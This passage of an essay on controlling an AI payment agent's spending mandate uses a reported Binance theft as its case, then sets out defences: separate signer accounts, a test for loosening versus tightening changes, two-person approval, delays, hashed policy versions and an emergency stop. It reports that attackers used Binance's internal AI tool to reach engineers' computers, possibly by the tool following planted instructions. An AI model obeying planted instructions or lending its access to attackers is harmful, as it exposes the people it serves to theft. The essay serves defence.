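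The attackers also had the signing service approve a delegation, an Ethereum feature that lets an account authorize a contract to act for it. This gave a contract they controlled partial rights over one of Binance's wallets. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers took almost $400 million in the first transactions and then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, which leaves roughly $4.5 billion for the later stages. Because a delegation changes who can spend, a signer should treat it as a change to the mandate, even though it arrives as an ordinary signature request.

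Binance has established that the attackers used its AI tool to reach two computers, and it lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques. According to Onchain Diary, Binance's report does not explain how they used the tool. The tool could have followed planted instructions, or the attackers could have used access it already had.

Accounts of the tool's importance differ. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but the article's timeline shows them using it nine days before the theft to reach the engineers' computers. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames in the headline employees who wrote software by describing it to an AI model. The first engineer was looking for an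 AI coding tool, but the published sequence of events does not attribute the theft to AI-written code.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI tool. He says the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, did not require a model.

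Segal's reading fits the evidence best. The tool may have been essential for reaching the two computers, or it may have saved the attackers a few days, but the size of the loss depended on what they could do with control of them. If a deployment token had not led to the signing service, or if the service had refused delegations and enforced a cap, that control would have been worth much less.

### Making changes harder than payments

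The treasury company could fix the problem of a shared login by putting the guard and the signer in separate cloud accounts, with different administrators and deployment systems. The signer would also need its own copy of the most important limits, because otherwise the guard's administrator could still get it to sign anything. The company would then have a second set of accounts to maintain and longer delays when someone is away. If a small company has only one person who can do this work, it could have an outside provider run the signer while the owner keeps the key that changes the signer's limits.

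The other remedies should depend on whether a change loosens or tightens the mandate. A new mandate *M*′ tightens the old mandate *M* if, after any history *h*, *M* would also have approved every transaction *t* that *M*′ approves:

*M*′(*t*, *h*) = yes ⇒ *M*(*t*, *h*) = yes

Any change that fails this test is a loosening, and some changes that look strict do fail it.

| Proposed change | Type | Reason |
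|---|---|---|
| Lower the invoice limit from $5,000 to $4,000 | Tightening | It allows no new payment |
| Remove a former supplier | Tightening | It allows no new payment |
| Replace a supplier's address | Loosening | The new address could not receive money before |
| Change "$20,000 in any 24 hours" to "$15,000 in any 12 hours" | Loosening | It allows up to $30,000 in 24 hours |
| Use a new price source | Treat as loosening | It could hide losses that the old source would show |
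| Install a new version of the guard | Treat as loosening | Showing that it approves nothing new is difficult |

**Multi-party approval.** Loosening the mandate should require two people, each approving the exact change on a trusted device. One person should be able to tighten it alone, so that they can remove a suspicious payee without waiting for a colleague. An attacker with one administrator's account could then set every limit to zero. Genuine invoices would go unpaid until two people restored the limits, but the money would stay in the account. Two approvals help less if both people rely on the same website to see the change, as the Bybit signers did.

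**Delayed changes.** If a change that loosens the mandate takes effect only after 48 hours, the old mandate applies in the meantime. An attacker who controlled both the agent and the change procedure could make at most $40,000 of invoice payments during those two days, and only to listed suppliers. The company would have time to cancel the change if someone read the notice, so the notice has to go through a channel that the administrator's account cannot switch off. The delay should count only working days, so that it cannot run out over a weekend. It mainly affects payments to new suppliers. If a first invoice is urgent, an employee can approve that one payment on a trusted device without changing the mandate.

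**Versioned and hashed policies.** Each mandate gets a version number, and the approvers sign a hash of its contents. Before signing a payment, the signer checks that the guard used the latest approved version. Without this check, an attacker could try to reinstall an older, looser mandate, which still has valid signatures. If the company records the hash with each payment, it can later find every payment that passed under a faulty version. The Policy Decision Record that Algithami proposes for auditing could hold this information. The drawback is administrative work, since approvers must sign a new version for every new supplier. Hashing also doesn't detect mistakes in the mandate they sign.

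In an emergency, any one of several employees should be able to stop all payments, but restarting them should take two. The stop has to work at the signer or in the smart contract, because an attacker may control the agent and the guard. It must also cancel permissions that the signer has already granted, since a contract with delegated rights may not need another signature.

Binance had no such procedure ready, and Greig reports that it lost valuable time working out during the attack how to revoke access. The wallet's protection against a single stolen key made revocation harder because, as Onchain Diary explains, no single key could revoke the delegation either. The theft began at 20:05 UTC, and Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10, about four hours later. Binance (2026) says that it has since tightened the risk controls on its wallet services, and that about $2.85 billion of the stolen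 assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

A false alarm would delay the treasury's invoices, and it could do more harm if the company had a currency conversion to finish by a deadline. Rehearsals also take time, but they would show whether the stop works and whether the people who can use it know how.

An emergency stop helps only after someone raises the alarm. In The Jerusalem Post, Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake employer's coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He does not know whether this happened at Binance. He recommends that the company announce in advance that it will not punish anyone for such a report, which would cost almost nothing.
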